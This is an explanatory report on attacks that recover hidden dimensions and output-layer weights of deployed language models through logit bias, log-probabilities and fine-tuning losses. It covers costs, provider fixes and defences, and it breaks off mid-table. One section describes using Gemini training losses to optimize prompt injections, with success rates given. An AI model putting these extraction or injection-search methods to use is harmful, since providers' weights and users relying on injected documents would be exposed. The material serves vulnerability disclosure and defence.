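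The last three methods use no log-probabilities. They make the model always choose its most likely token, then find how much bias another token needs to overtake it. "Moon" overtakes "mat" at a bias of 3, so its logit must be 3 lower. Adjusting many tokens at once is more efficient because each answer then shows that one token beat all the others. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if logits are spread evenly over their range, any attack of this kind needs about three queries per logit for 18 bits of precision. Their best method needs 3.7, so it can't be improved much.

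### Five production models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then used the most precise method in the table to attack five models that the company was serving on 1 January 2024. Ada and babbage are small models from the GPT-3 family, and babbage-002 is babbage's successor.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole output layer | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
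| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

Finding the hidden dimension takes fewer queries than recovering the layer because the attacker doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary. Logits for slightly more tokens than the hidden dimension are enough, which comes to about 4.2 million logits for babbage. Recovering the layer requires a logit for every token in the vocabulary for each answer. The researchers put this at fewer than 20 million queries for ada and 40 million for babbage.

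OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions. It asked the researchers not to publish the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data from the attack. The evidence that the entire layer can be recovered from a production model comes from ada and babbage. The researchers explain in the notes to their results that they didn't run that attack on the three newer models, to protect the weights, although they write elsewhere in the paper that it worked on all five. Carlini and colleagues also considered GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 vulnerable, but tested only the five models for which they had advance permission.

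The answers from ada and babbage also revealed that both models use LayerNorm, a common kind of normalization, just before the output layer. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension. As a result, the number of large singular values drops by one after the attacker subtracts the average answer, and both models showed this drop. The researchers couldn't check GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted its log-probabilities.

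### Finlayson and colleagues on GPT-3.5

Finlayson and colleagues attacked a different version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, in February 2024. OpenAI's service gave slightly different probabilities when they repeated a prompt, as if several copies of the model were running on different hardware. If the logits in one answer came from different copies, they would be inconsistent with each other. The researchers therefore left the two most likely tokens without a bias in every query. The gap between those tokens' log-probabilities identified the copy, but this left only three of the top five places for new tokens.

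Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 answers and found a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. But they estimated a hidden dimension of 4,096, arguing that faulty answers can only add dimensions and that model designers traditionally choose powers of two. The first argument is sound. The second is weak, because Babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536 and GPT-2 XL has 1,600, neither of which is a power of two. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models of that width do. Their measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 on the hidden dimension, while the figures of 4,096 and 7 billion depend on how other developers build models.

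Finlayson and colleagues also found a use for the recovered directions, which they call the model's image. In the five-token example, anyone who has the first two answers needs only two logits from the next to work out the rest. If "mat" is 5 and "roof" is 4, the new answer must be the answer to prompt 1 plus twice the answer to prompt 2, which gives the other three logits. For a model like GPT-3.5, they estimated that this reduces the queries needed for a complete answer from at least 20,000 to about 800. Collecting the image first would cost between $410 and $2,724, depending on the method. An attacker could then copy the model's behaviour from full sets of probabilities much more cheaply.

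The image can also reveal how a provider has changed a model. Finlayson and colleagues found that an answer from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M fitted that checkpoint's image but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. If a model's answers change but its image doesn't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or trained only earlier layers. Full fine-tuning would change the whole image, while a LoRA adapter on the output layer would change it in only a few dimensions. A fine-tuning customer could use these differences to learn which layers the service trains, and Carlini and colleagues suggest a similar use. Neither group tried this on a fine-tuning service, and Finlayson and colleagues left the algorithm for detecting LoRA changes to future work.

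The two groups disagreed about what providers should do. Finlayson and colleagues saw no need for services to change. They thought the benefits outweighed the harm, because customers could check whether a provider had quietly replaced its model or was reselling someone else's. Carlini and colleagues reported the attack as a vulnerability, although they saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer. They were more concerned about the precedent, since nobody had previously extracted precise information about a deployed transformer's weights.

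### The unknown transform

An attacker can narrow down *G* because the normalization before the output layer gives every hidden state nearly the same length, so the hidden states lie close to a sphere. Multiplying a sphere by a matrix stretches it into an ellipsoid. The attacker can work out the stretch by fitting an ellipsoid to the logits, which leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

Carlini and colleagues showed this on Pythia-14M, a very small model, but considered it impractical for production models. For a hidden dimension of 1,024, the attacker would need about 526,000 complete answers, while the basic method needs slightly over 1,024. The time to solve the equations grows at most as the sixth power of the hidden dimension. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) repeated the step on a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64 and recovered the output layer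 almost perfectly, apart from the rotation.

No set of answers is enough to reveal the rotation. In the five-token example, swapping the two columns of the output layer and the two entries of every hidden state leaves all the logits the same. A rotation also leaves them the same, and Carlini and colleagues proved that the earlier layers of a transformer can always compensate for it. They suggest that the rotation might still be recoverable because providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and perhaps only one rotation would make every weight fit this format. Finding that rotation is extremely hard in general, and they didn't attempt it.

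### The layers below

Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending the attack to a second layer. The low-rank argument depends on the output layer being a plain matrix multiplication. Earlier layers apply nonlinear functions, so their outputs need not stay within a small number of dimensions.

Khilar argues that some of the weights below the output layer may not affect the model's answers at all, so no technique could recover them from those answers. His toy model has a nonlinear layer with 64 inputs, but the data reaching it vary in only eight directions. Weights that respond to the other 56 directions have no effect, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the layer's first matrix can change without changing any logit. This follows from how he built the model. If the inputs to a real layer vary in nearly every direction, far fewer of its weights can change without affecting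 the output. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic architectures as an open problem.

Access to the layer also matters. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, recovered weights from nonlinear layers inside small image transformers. They chose the exact numbers going into a layer, changed them slightly and measured how the output curved. Each hidden unit curves the output only along the direction of its own incoming weights, so several measurements give different mixtures of the same directions, which an attacker can separate. With 8,193 queries, the recovered directions had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the activation function, where 1 is a perfect match. A nonlinear function therefore doesn't protect a layer by itself, but customers of a language model don't have this kind of access because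 they can only send tokens.

*Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025) combined recovering the output layer with training a copy of the rest of the model. The researchers estimated the output layer of distilGPT-2, a model with 81 million parameters, from fewer than 10,000 queries. They then froze that layer and trained new layers beneath it to imitate the model's answers. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and their best six-layer copy had a perplexity 7.3% above the original's. But the original scored 1,826, which is about as uncertain as a random choice among 1,826 tokens. That is very poor for a working language model, so the copy's similar score is weak evidence that the method can copy a useful one.

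The attack also assumes that every answer includes unrounded logits for more tokens than the hidden dimension, but OpenAI returned five log-probabilities in 2024 and now returns at most 20. Gharami and colleagues say the layers below the last cannot be accessed from the outputs, so only the first half of their method recovers parameters.

A model's logits also show low-rank structure across longer pieces of text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) arranges the logits in a matrix that pairs many opening texts with many possible continuations, and measures how well a matrix of much lower rank approximates it. Such an approximation could help someone predict the model's answers, but unlike the output-layer attack, it doesn't give the values of particular weights.

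### Defences and their costs

Carlini and colleagues proposed several defences, most of which make the service less useful or the model more expensive.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks all of their methods | Customers can no longer steer or constrain answers this way |
| Offer only a list of banned tokens | Blocks all of their methods | Customers can ban tokens but can't make them more or less likely |
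| Forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query | Makes the attack about ten times as expensive | Customers lose the combination but keep each feature |
| Limit biased queries for each prompt | Leaves the attacker with too few logits per answer | The provider has to track and compare all customers' queries |
| Add noise to the logits | Makes the recovered weights less accurate | Probabilities become less accurate for everyone |
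| Add false dimensions to the output layer | Gives the attacker the wrong hidden dimension | Almost no effect on answers |
| Add a nonlinear step to the output layer | Removes the low rank | The model needs a much larger final matrix |

The last defence would be a complete fix, but it could make the output layer much larger. The final matrix would need more columns than the vocabulary has tokens. For LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, that means over a billion weights, about eight times as many as the output layer of the narrowest LLaMA model has now. Finlayson and colleagues mention other architectures without the low-rank limit, but a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

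A provider could limit biased queries, but a limit that depended on the hidden dimension would reveal that dimension. An attacker could also spread queries over many accounts, so the provider would have to pool records across customers, which creates a privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues considered detecting suspicious patterns of queries as well, but attackers have often evaded such systems.

Adding noise to the logits protects the weights better than it protects the hidden dimension. When Khilar added random errors to his toy model's logits, the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion, but the singular values still gave the right hidden dimension even when the errors were as large as the typical logit. Storing the weights at lower precision offers even less protection. Carlini and colleagues reduced LLaMA 7B from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and recovered the same hidden dimension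 with the same number of queries.

### What Google and OpenAI changed

Carlini and colleagues describe the timeline in a post about the attack. They had found the basic method in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on production services. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. After the usual 90-day disclosure period, Google changed its service, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. At OpenAI, logit bias no longer affected the returned log-probabilities. Anthropic didn't have to change anything, because it had never offered logit bias.

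These changes made the attack more expensive but not impossible. The methods that use only generated tokens still worked wherever customers could set a logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting GPT-3.5's image would cost about $16,000 without log-probabilities, compared with $410 for their cheapest method that uses them. They also pointed out that an attacker has to pay only once and can share the result.

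Log-probabilities reveal some details even without logit bias. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) uses the shared constant from the softmax to infer how a model stores its logits. In the three-token example, adding 3.349 to each log-probability gives the whole numbers 3, 2 and 0, which suggests that the original logits came from a coarse set of values. The researchers searched for such a constant and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The method needs 20 log-probabilities from a single query, and it reveals the number format but no weights. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis et al., 2026) concludes that current services don't restrict their outputs enough to hide the architecture completely.

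Carlini and colleagues expected that attackers might replace logit bias with other settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Fine-tuning offers a more direct replacement, which is the loss on a target token the customer chooses.

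## November 2024 to April 2025: base-model probabilities in Gemini's training loss

In 2024 Google let developers fine-tune Gemini models through the Gemini API. The API returned the training loss for every step but no log-probabilities for ordinary prompts. Labunets and colleagues found that they could get much of the missing information from the training losses, even for answers that Gemini would almost never give.

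Their aim was prompt injection, which means hiding text in a document so that a model reading it follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Finding effective text is easier when each attempt gets a score, and they used the training loss as that score. Their tests of the loss itself are more relevant here because they show what a fine-tuning customer could learn about the base model.

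### Training without changing the model

Starting a job took between a few seconds and several minutes, and Labunets and colleagues wanted to measure many examples at once. The first loss of a job describes the base model at any learning rate. With a tiny learning rate, the later losses effectively do too, so a job with 1,000 examples and a batch size of one returns 1,000 usable losses.

The customer also writes the answers, so the losses can cover text that the model would never generate. Even nonsense has a loss, because the softmax gives every token some probability.

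In one example, the prompt was "Repeat this: quick brown fox." Labunets and colleagues kept the prompt the same and replaced more and more of the model's own answer with nonsense.

| Answer in the training example | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Quick brown fox | 16.08243 |
| Ham brown fox | 41.72246 |
| Ham oss fox | 57.49492 |
| Ham ossgebnis. | 75.69193 |

The loss is 25.64 higher for the second answer than for the first. If the whole difference comes from the answers' log-probabilities, the second answer is about 137 billion times less likely than the first. A customer who could only sample text would then need at least that many samples, on average, to see it once.

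The first row shows that the reported loss must also include something else. Otherwise, a loss of 16.08 would mean the model had a one in ten million chance of giving this answer. But the model did give this answer, and the prompt had only asked it to repeat three words.

### Constant losses in a fixed order

The API accepted learning rates down to about 10⁻⁴⁵, close to the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Labunets and colleagues trained on the same examples at various rates between 10⁻⁴⁵ and 10⁻¹³ and got the same losses to the last reported digit.

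This test would also have given the same losses each time if the service had quietly replaced every very small learning rate with some larger minimum, even though the model would then have been changing during the job. A second test makes this unlikely. The researchers submitted one text once, another twice and a third three times, and the six losses likewise contained one value once, another twice and a third three times. The service processed the copies at different steps, so their equal losses mean that the steps in between hadn't measurably changed the model.

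The researchers designed the six-example test to find out whether the service shuffled the examples. The service did shuffle them, so the losses came back in a different order from the texts. However, it always used the same order for jobs with the same number of examples, apparently because it used a fixed random seed. A customer who worked out the order once could reuse it for every later job of that size.

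Labunets and colleagues had a quick way to infer the original order from a single job. They submitted one prompt with increasingly corrupted answers, as in the table above, and sorted the losses, assuming that each corruption would raise the loss. They tested this on jobs of 100 to 1,000 examples, with five runs at each size. On average, 3.6% of the positions were wrong at 100 examples and 7.4% at 1,000.

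They also had an exact method, which relies on repeated texts. For a job of nine examples, the customer needs three texts with different, known losses, called *a*, *b* and *c*. One job contains them in the order *aaabbbccc* and another in the order *abcabcabc*. If a position in the returned list shows *b* for the first job and *c* for the second, it belongs to the sixth example, because only that example has this combination. The same approach works for larger jobs.

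A search for good prompts can work despite some mistakes in the order, so the quick method was enough for the attack. Measuring probabilities would require the exact method, because in a job of 1,000 examples the quick one would assign about one loss in 14 to the wrong text.

### What the reported loss contains

Google's documentation didn't explain how the service computed the loss. In *Fine-tuning gemini-1.5-flash*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user Al_Shayda described a loss that fell from 229 to 65 during training and asked what these "points" were. The reply said only that they were values of the loss function. The reported losses can hardly be averages per token, because even a random guess among a million tokens has a loss of only 13.8. They are more likely sums over many tokens.

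To find out what the loss measured, Labunets and colleagues compared it with log-probabilities from Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, which they assumed ran the same base model as the fine-tuning service. Vertex AI gave the average log-probability per token for responses it generated. The researchers took three prompts, including requests for an essay on exercise and for information about elves and fairies, and cut off the model's answers at different lengths. At each length, they compared the training loss with the negative log-probability of the whole answer.

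The two figures rose together. The gap between them stayed nearly constant as an answer got longer, but it differed from prompt to prompt. The researchers concluded that the loss probably has the form

loss = *K*(*X*) − ln *P*(*Y* | *X*),

where *X* is the prompt, *Y* is the answer and *K*(*X*) is a number that depends only on the prompt.

They couldn't establish where *K*(*X*) comes from. They suggest that the service might count the prompt's tokens in the loss as well as the answer's, perhaps along with some hidden formatting tokens. In that case, the reported loss would be the negative log-probability of the prompt and the answer together, so *K*(*X*) would itself contain information about the base model.

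Labunets and colleagues then tested the formula on ten open-ended questions. For each answer length, they fitted a straight line relating the ten losses to the ten log-probabilities. The fit's *R*², which is 1 if all the points lie exactly on the line, approached 1 for long answers. The formula predicts this, because *K*(*X*) stays the same as the answer grows and so matters less.

For example, suppose *K*(*X*) typically varies by 10 between prompts and the average log-probability per token by 0.2. With 50-token answers, the total log-probability also varies by 10, so *R*² is about 0.5. With 1,000-token answers, it varies by 200, so *R*² is about 0.998.

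A customer can't get an accurate probability from the loss, even when the fit is nearly perfect. In this example, the unknown term *K*(*X*) shifts the result by about 10, which changes the probability by a factor of 22,000. *K*(*X*) cancels only if the customer compares two answers to the same prompt. In the three-token model from the first section, the losses for "mat" and "roof" would be 0.349 + *K* and 1.349 + *K*. Their difference is 1 whatever *K* is, and the two logits also differ by 1.

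The evidence for using the loss this way is good but incomplete. The researchers say only that the gap is nearly constant for a given prompt, so it is unclear how precise such a comparison is. They also had log-probabilities only for answers the model had generated itself. For answers it would never generate, support for the formula comes from how training normally works and from examples such as the corrupted "quick brown fox", where the losses rise as expected.

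The signal was weaker when the researchers compared different prompts with short answers. They used three trivia questions, about Scooby-Doo's breed, the first US president and the name of agent 007. They made ten versions of a question by adding a random token to the end, keeping only those that didn't change the model's answer. They then picked the version with the lowest training loss and checked its rank among the ten by log-probability. In 100 trials for each question, the pick was usually among the top few but not always the best.

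The formula suggests why. Each version is a different prompt, so *K*(*X*) may differ between them. The answer is short and the model gives it a high probability, so its log-probability is close to zero in every version. The differences the researchers wanted to measure could therefore easily be smaller than the changes in *K*(*X*).

### Whether the signal was usable

Labunets and colleagues tested the signal on 40 prompt injections from PurpleLlama, a collection of security tests from Meta. For each injection, they ran 90 fine-tuning jobs with 1,000 texts each and used the 90,000 losses to guide a search for a more effective version. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

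| Success rate | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search with random values | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with training losses | 65.3% | 82.0% |

The search with random values also beat the original injections, partly because the researchers kept the best result from each search, which helps even if the search has no information to go on. The difference between the last two rows is a better measure of what the losses contributed. That difference is about 21 percentage points for both models, and the standard deviations were only around four points, so the losses clearly contained usable information. But a search can succeed even if its scores are only right more often than wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately the losses reveal probabilities.

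Much of the advantage was specific to the model that had produced the losses. When the researchers tried what each search had found on other Gemini models, the search with real losses beat the search with random values by at most 11 points, and sometimes by almost nothing. This suggests that the losses mostly reflected the model being measured, not just which texts work well on language models in general.

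The measurements were cheap but slow. Google charged nothing for fine-tuning at the time, and the inference queries for scoring all the attacks cost less than $10. A job with 1,000 examples took about 10 minutes on Gemini 1.0 Pro (roughly 100 losses a minute) and up to 40 minutes on Gemini 1.5 Flash (roughly 25 a minute). Running several jobs at once from one account slowed them down, but the researchers didn't run into any limit on the number of jobs.

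### Google's fix and its cost to honest users

The researchers reported the problem to Google on 18 November 2024. By April 2025, Google had raised the minimum learning rate from 10⁻⁴⁵ to 0.001 and the minimum batch size from one to four. In a statement quoted by Labunets and colleagues, Google said that the higher learning rate would "rule out small perturbations" and that, with the larger batches, attackers could "no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs".

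Both limits make it harder to measure many texts in one job. At a learning rate of 0.001, the model changes during the job, so later losses no longer describe the base model. Each reported loss also combines four examples. But the first step still starts from the base model, so if the service accepted a job with four copies of one example, the first loss should have revealed the base model's loss on that example. Each job would then have supplied one value instead of 1,000. Labunets and colleagues didn't test this, but it suggests that the measurements were still possible after the fix, though far slower.

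Labunets and colleagues argue that such limits also hurt honest customers. Data sets of different sizes call for different learning rates, and a low rate often makes training more stable. They add that fine-tuning is expensive to offer, so a provider would find it hard to justify making it less useful.

Some ordinary jobs would have exceeded the new limits. The example in Google's *Fine-tuning tutorial* used a learning rate of 0.001, the new minimum, but its batch size of two would have broken the rules. Another developer, Michael, wrote on Google's forum about a job of 50 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0002, a fifth of the new minimum. These two cases don't show how many customers the limits affected, and the tutorial's batch size would have been easy to change.

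To make the losses differ noticeably from the base model's, Google needed a minimum learning rate close to the rates customers actually used. A much lower minimum wouldn't have affected honest customers, who have no need for a rate of 10⁻¹³, but it might not have helped much. Even a rate of one millionth barely changes the loss in the three-token example.

Labunets and colleagues saw problems with other defences as well:

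- **A new random order for every job** would stop customers from reusing a known order. They could still submit one text at a time, or repeat each text a different number of times to identify its loss.
- **Secrecy about the loss formula** makes the attack weaker, but the researchers had succeeded without knowing the exact formula.
- **Scanning the training data for malicious content** can fail if customers encode the data. It would do even less against someone who only wants to measure probabilities, because harmless text would serve just as well.

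The new limits mattered on the Gemini API only until May 2025. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the company deprecated Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 that month, and the service has had no model that customers can fine-tune since. The page, which Google last updated in November 2025, says that Vertex AI still supports fine-tuning and that Google plans to bring fine-tuning back to the Gemini API. It doesn't mention security as a reason for the gap.

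### Settings at other services

Labunets and colleagues also compared the settings of four fine-tuning services as of April 2025. Amazon offered the service for Anthropic's models.

| Service | Lowest learning-rate setting | Seed for the order of examples | Smallest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | 10⁻³ (10⁻⁴⁵ before 2025) | Fixed | 4 (1 before 2025) |
| Vertex AI | 10⁻⁴⁵ | Fixed | Automatic |
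| OpenAI | 10⁻⁵ (10⁻³¹ before 2025) | Chosen by the customer | 1 |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | 10⁻¹ | Fixed | Automatic |

The researchers couldn't recheck the Vertex AI limits in April 2025 because of login errors, so that row may have been out of date.

The values in the learning-rate column aren't all directly comparable, because some services take a multiplier instead of a learning rate. Google's *Tuning API*, the reference page for its business service, describes the setting as a multiplier on a default rate. OpenAI also uses a multiplier, and *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports that the company's documentation didn't explain it. If OpenAI's default rate were 0.0001, for example, a multiplier of 10⁻⁵ would give a learning rate of 10⁻⁹, a million times lower than the Gemini API's minimum. The 0.1 listed for Anthropic's models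 is probably a multiplier too, since it would be extremely high for a learning rate.

Based on these customer settings alone, OpenAI's service looks more open to this kind of measurement than the Gemini API did after the fix. An OpenAI customer could train on one example at a time, control the order and probably keep the model almost unchanged. But how much a customer could learn would also depend on how each service computed its loss and how precisely it reported the figures, which this comparison doesn't cover.

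Labunets and colleagues were trying their attack on GPT-4 models, with multipliers as low as 10⁻³¹, when OpenAI introduced its minimum around January 2025. They hadn't reported anything to OpenAI and didn't know why the company made the change. The paper demonstrates the attack only on Gemini. Its reviewers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy pointed out that nobody yet knew which other services might be vulnerable. The researchers encouraged others to find out.

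Fine-tuning gave the researchers loss values that they couldn't get through inference. Even on Gemini, they used these losses only to compare texts and didn't try to work out any of the model's weights.

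## How much loss curves and other training metrics could reveal about weights

To recover weights from training losses, an attacker would need far more values than Labunets and colleagues needed to rank texts, and would have to know exactly what each value measures.

### What OpenAI, Google and Amazon report

Microsoft also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* defines the metrics more clearly than OpenAI does. As of May 2026, the training loss covers one batch at one step, while the full validation loss comes at the end of each epoch. Token accuracy is the share of target tokens the model predicted correctly. In Microsoft's example, a batch has three answers of two tokens each and the model gets five of the six tokens right, so the accuracy is 0.83.

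According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, as of July 2026 the business service formerly called Vertex AI reports the loss, token accuracy and number of predicted tokens at every training step. Google lists these metrics only for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the same page shows how to tune the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job*, as of May 2026 customers of Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon's cloud business, receive a file with the loss and perplexity for every step. Perplexity is normally *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token, so it gives no information beyond the loss.

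| Metric | OpenAI models, May 2026 | Google, July 2026 | Bedrock, May 2026 | Does inference give the same information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Per step | Per step | Per step | Only if it returns log-probabilities for the target tokens |
| Validation loss | Per epoch | Per validation step | Per step | Only if it returns log-probabilities for the target tokens |
| Token accuracy | Per step and per epoch | Per step | Not listed | Yes, usually with more queries |
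| Evaluation scores | Separate tool | Optional, after the job | Separate tool | Yes, from the tuned model's answers |
| Log-probability of each token | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | For the top 5 or 20 tokens, or not at all |

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google don't list a loss for each token or example, so a customer who wants the loss of a single example needs a batch size of one. OpenAI and Microsoft let customers choose the batch size, but Google's page doesn't list that setting.

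An undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine Tune GPT-3.5 Results File*, shows how the number of losses depends on the batch size. A customer had trained GPT-3.5 on 12 examples for eight epochs, 400 examples for three epochs, and 4,000 examples for three epochs. The results files had 96, 1,200 and 1,500 rows, respectively. The two smaller jobs therefore produced one row per example in each epoch, and the largest produced one row for every eight examples. This fits the default batch size that Microsoft describes, 0.2% of the training examples, which is eight for a file of 4,000. With the batch size set to one, the largest job should have produced 12,000 rows.

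The providers don't document how many digits they report. OpenAI's *List fine-tuning checkpoints* (May 2026) describes the metrics only as numbers. Its sample losses, such as 0.167, have three decimals, but they may be only illustrations. AWS's *TrainingMetrics* (March 2026) describes a single loss for the whole job, given as a floating-point number, a format that usually holds at least seven digits. The losses that Labunets and colleagues received from Gemini had five decimals.

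### Hidden tokens in OpenAI's loss

Even a precise loss is hard to use if it includes something the customer doesn't know about. *OpenAI finetuning metrics*, a post from November 2025, describes tests of what OpenAI's figures measure. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 conversations in which every answer was a one-token colour name. The colours were equally common, so the model could only guess. With two colours, its accuracy should have been about 0.5, but OpenAI reported around 0.83.

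The researchers concluded that OpenAI averages loss and accuracy over three tokens. One is the colour, and the other two never appear in the visible answer. One of these hidden tokens is probably the marker that ends an answer. If the model always predicts both hidden tokens correctly, the accuracy is 1 for a correct colour and 0.67 for a wrong one, and the reported loss is a third of the loss on the colour alone. For two equally likely colours, the accuracy averages 0.83 and the reported loss is 0.231 instead of 0.693.

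The results also fitted this explanation with three, five and six colours. Preliminary tests suggested that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano behave the same way, but the researchers hadn't tested longer answers.

The hidden tokens would cause more trouble for someone measuring the base model, because in these tests training had already made those tokens highly probable. A base model may give the end marker a higher probability after "mat" than after "roof". If the loss includes the end marker, the difference between the two answers' losses also includes this effect, and the customer can't separate it from the log-probabilities of "mat" and "roof". A loss rounded to three decimals can also be off by 0.0005, and multiplying by three to undo the averaging raises the possible error to 0.0015.

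### When the figures add to inference

A training loss is most informative for models whose inference service returns no probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini return the top 20 probabilities, OpenAI's models on Azure return the top five, and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude return none.

For a Claude model on Bedrock, any loss on a chosen answer would therefore be new information. For GPT-5, however, Microsoft offers only reinforcement fine-tuning as of May 2026, in a private preview. The model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The customer doesn't choose the target tokens, so the loss doesn't give the probability of a chosen text. AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026) describes a similar service on Bedrock, which shows reward scores and accuracy alongside the loss.

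Token accuracy reveals much less than the loss. For one example with a one-token answer, it shows only whether the target was the model's most likely token, which a customer can also find out by querying the model. For a 50-token answer, it gives the number of correct predictions but not which predictions were correct. A customer could learn both through inference, with one query per token, if the service lets customers write the beginning of the model's answer.

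Google's count of predicted tokens may help a customer interpret the loss, for example by exposing hidden tokens, but the count depends on the text and its formatting, not on the weights. Google can also score the tuned model's answers, for example by rating their fluency or comparing them with reference answers. These optional scores don't add anything, because the customer can request the same answers and score them independently.

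An attacker could use validation loss to get around a minimum batch size. *OpenAI finetuning metrics* used a validation file with a single conversation, so the validation loss measured that conversation alone, even though each training batch held about eight conversations. But a job that measures the same conversation at every step yields few different values, so an attacker who needs millions of them would do better with training losses.

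### What a loss curve adds to a single loss

A loss curve is the series of losses from a training job. At an ordinary learning rate, it shows how the model responds to training as well as how it performed at the start. Suppose a job trains on the same example at every step. With the simplest optimizer and a small learning rate, the first drop in the loss is approximately

learning rate × squared length of the gradient.

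The gradient's squared length is the sum of the squares of its entries. In the three-token model from the first section, with "roof" as the target, it is 5.24. At a learning rate of 0.001, the loss falls by about 0.0052. A customer who knew the learning rate could divide the drop in loss by it to estimate the squared length, which they couldn't work out from the starting loss of 1.349 alone. But the squared length combines six gradient entries, so the customer couldn't use it to work out any individual entry.

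Training on one example and measuring another could reveal more. Suppose the service trains only the output layer. After one step on example 1, the loss on example 2 falls by approximately

learning rate × (*e*₁·*e*₂) × (*h*₁·*h*₂),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error vectors and *h*₁ and *h*₂ the hidden states. If the examples have hidden states (2, 1) and (0, 1) and both have "roof" as the target, the product of the errors is 0.72 and the product of the hidden states is 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, the loss on the second example falls by 0.00072.

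A customer who already knew all the probabilities would know the errors and could work out *h*₁·*h*₂. With enough pairs of prompts, these products would determine the hidden states up to a rotation or reflection. Combined with the 2024 attack, they would determine the unknown matrix *G* to the same extent. In principle, then, a loss curve can contain information about weights that is much harder to get from the base model's logits alone. This conclusion comes from a calculation for an idealized service, not from an experiment.

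Real services differ from this idealized one in ways that make the loss curve hard to interpret. Microsoft defines its learning rate multiplier as a multiple of the rate used in pre-training, the model's original training, but doesn't give that rate. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* (June 2026) describes default settings that OpenAI chooses according to the size of the data set. Without knowing the learning rate, a user can't work out the length of the gradient from the first drop in the loss, because doubling the rate and halving the gradient's squared length would produce the same drop. Many optimizers also rescale the gradient before changing the weights, so the formulas above don't hold for them.

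LoRA adds another unknown because its matrix *A* usually starts with random values. Microsoft uses LoRA for fine-tuning, and Google lets customers choose the size of the adapter. The other matrix, *B*, starts at zero. Only *B* changes in the first step, because the gradient for *A* is zero as long as *B* is. How far the loss falls depends on *Ax*, the layer's input multiplied by the random values in *A*.

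In the three-token example, a rank-1 adapter on the output layer might start with *A* = (1, 0) or *A* = (0, 1). The input is (2, 1), so *Ax* is 2 with the first adapter and 1 with the second. At a learning rate of 0.001, the loss falls by about 0.0042 with the first and 0.0010 with the second. One curve therefore starts out about four times as steep as the other, even though the base weights are identical. When a service trains adapters in many layers, the loss reflects only their combined effect.

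Customers can control some of this variation. Microsoft lets them set a seed and expects jobs with the same seed and settings to give the same results, except in rare cases. A customer could then repeat a job with one setting changed, but comparing the two jobs wouldn't reveal the starting values of *A*, the base learning rate or how the optimizer works.

Saved checkpoints show more directly than loss curves how training changed a model. As of August 2026, OpenAI keeps usable checkpoints from the last three epochs of a job. Microsoft also creates one when a customer pauses a job, if the checkpoint passes a safety evaluation, and a customer can pause after a single step. The customer can query a checkpoint with any prompt, whereas the loss curve covers only the training and validation examples. If the service also returns log-probabilities for the checkpoint, the customer can see how training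 changed the probabilities of several tokens at once.

### How long recovering the output layer would take

A loss on a one-token answer could supply one of the log-probabilities used in the output-layer attack, so that attack gives a rough idea of how many losses an attacker would need. The estimates below are calculations, not the results of an attack.

Suppose a model has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's vocabulary according to Carlini and colleagues. Finding the hidden dimension then takes slightly more than 4,096 × 4,096 values, or about 16.8 million. Recovering the output layer up to the unknown matrix *G* takes about 4,096 × 100,000 values, or 410 million.

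In the Gemini study, a job with 1,000 examples took about ten minutes on Gemini 1.0 Pro, so jobs run one after another would return about 144,000 losses a day.

| Target | Losses needed | Jobs of 1,000 examples | Time for one stream of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
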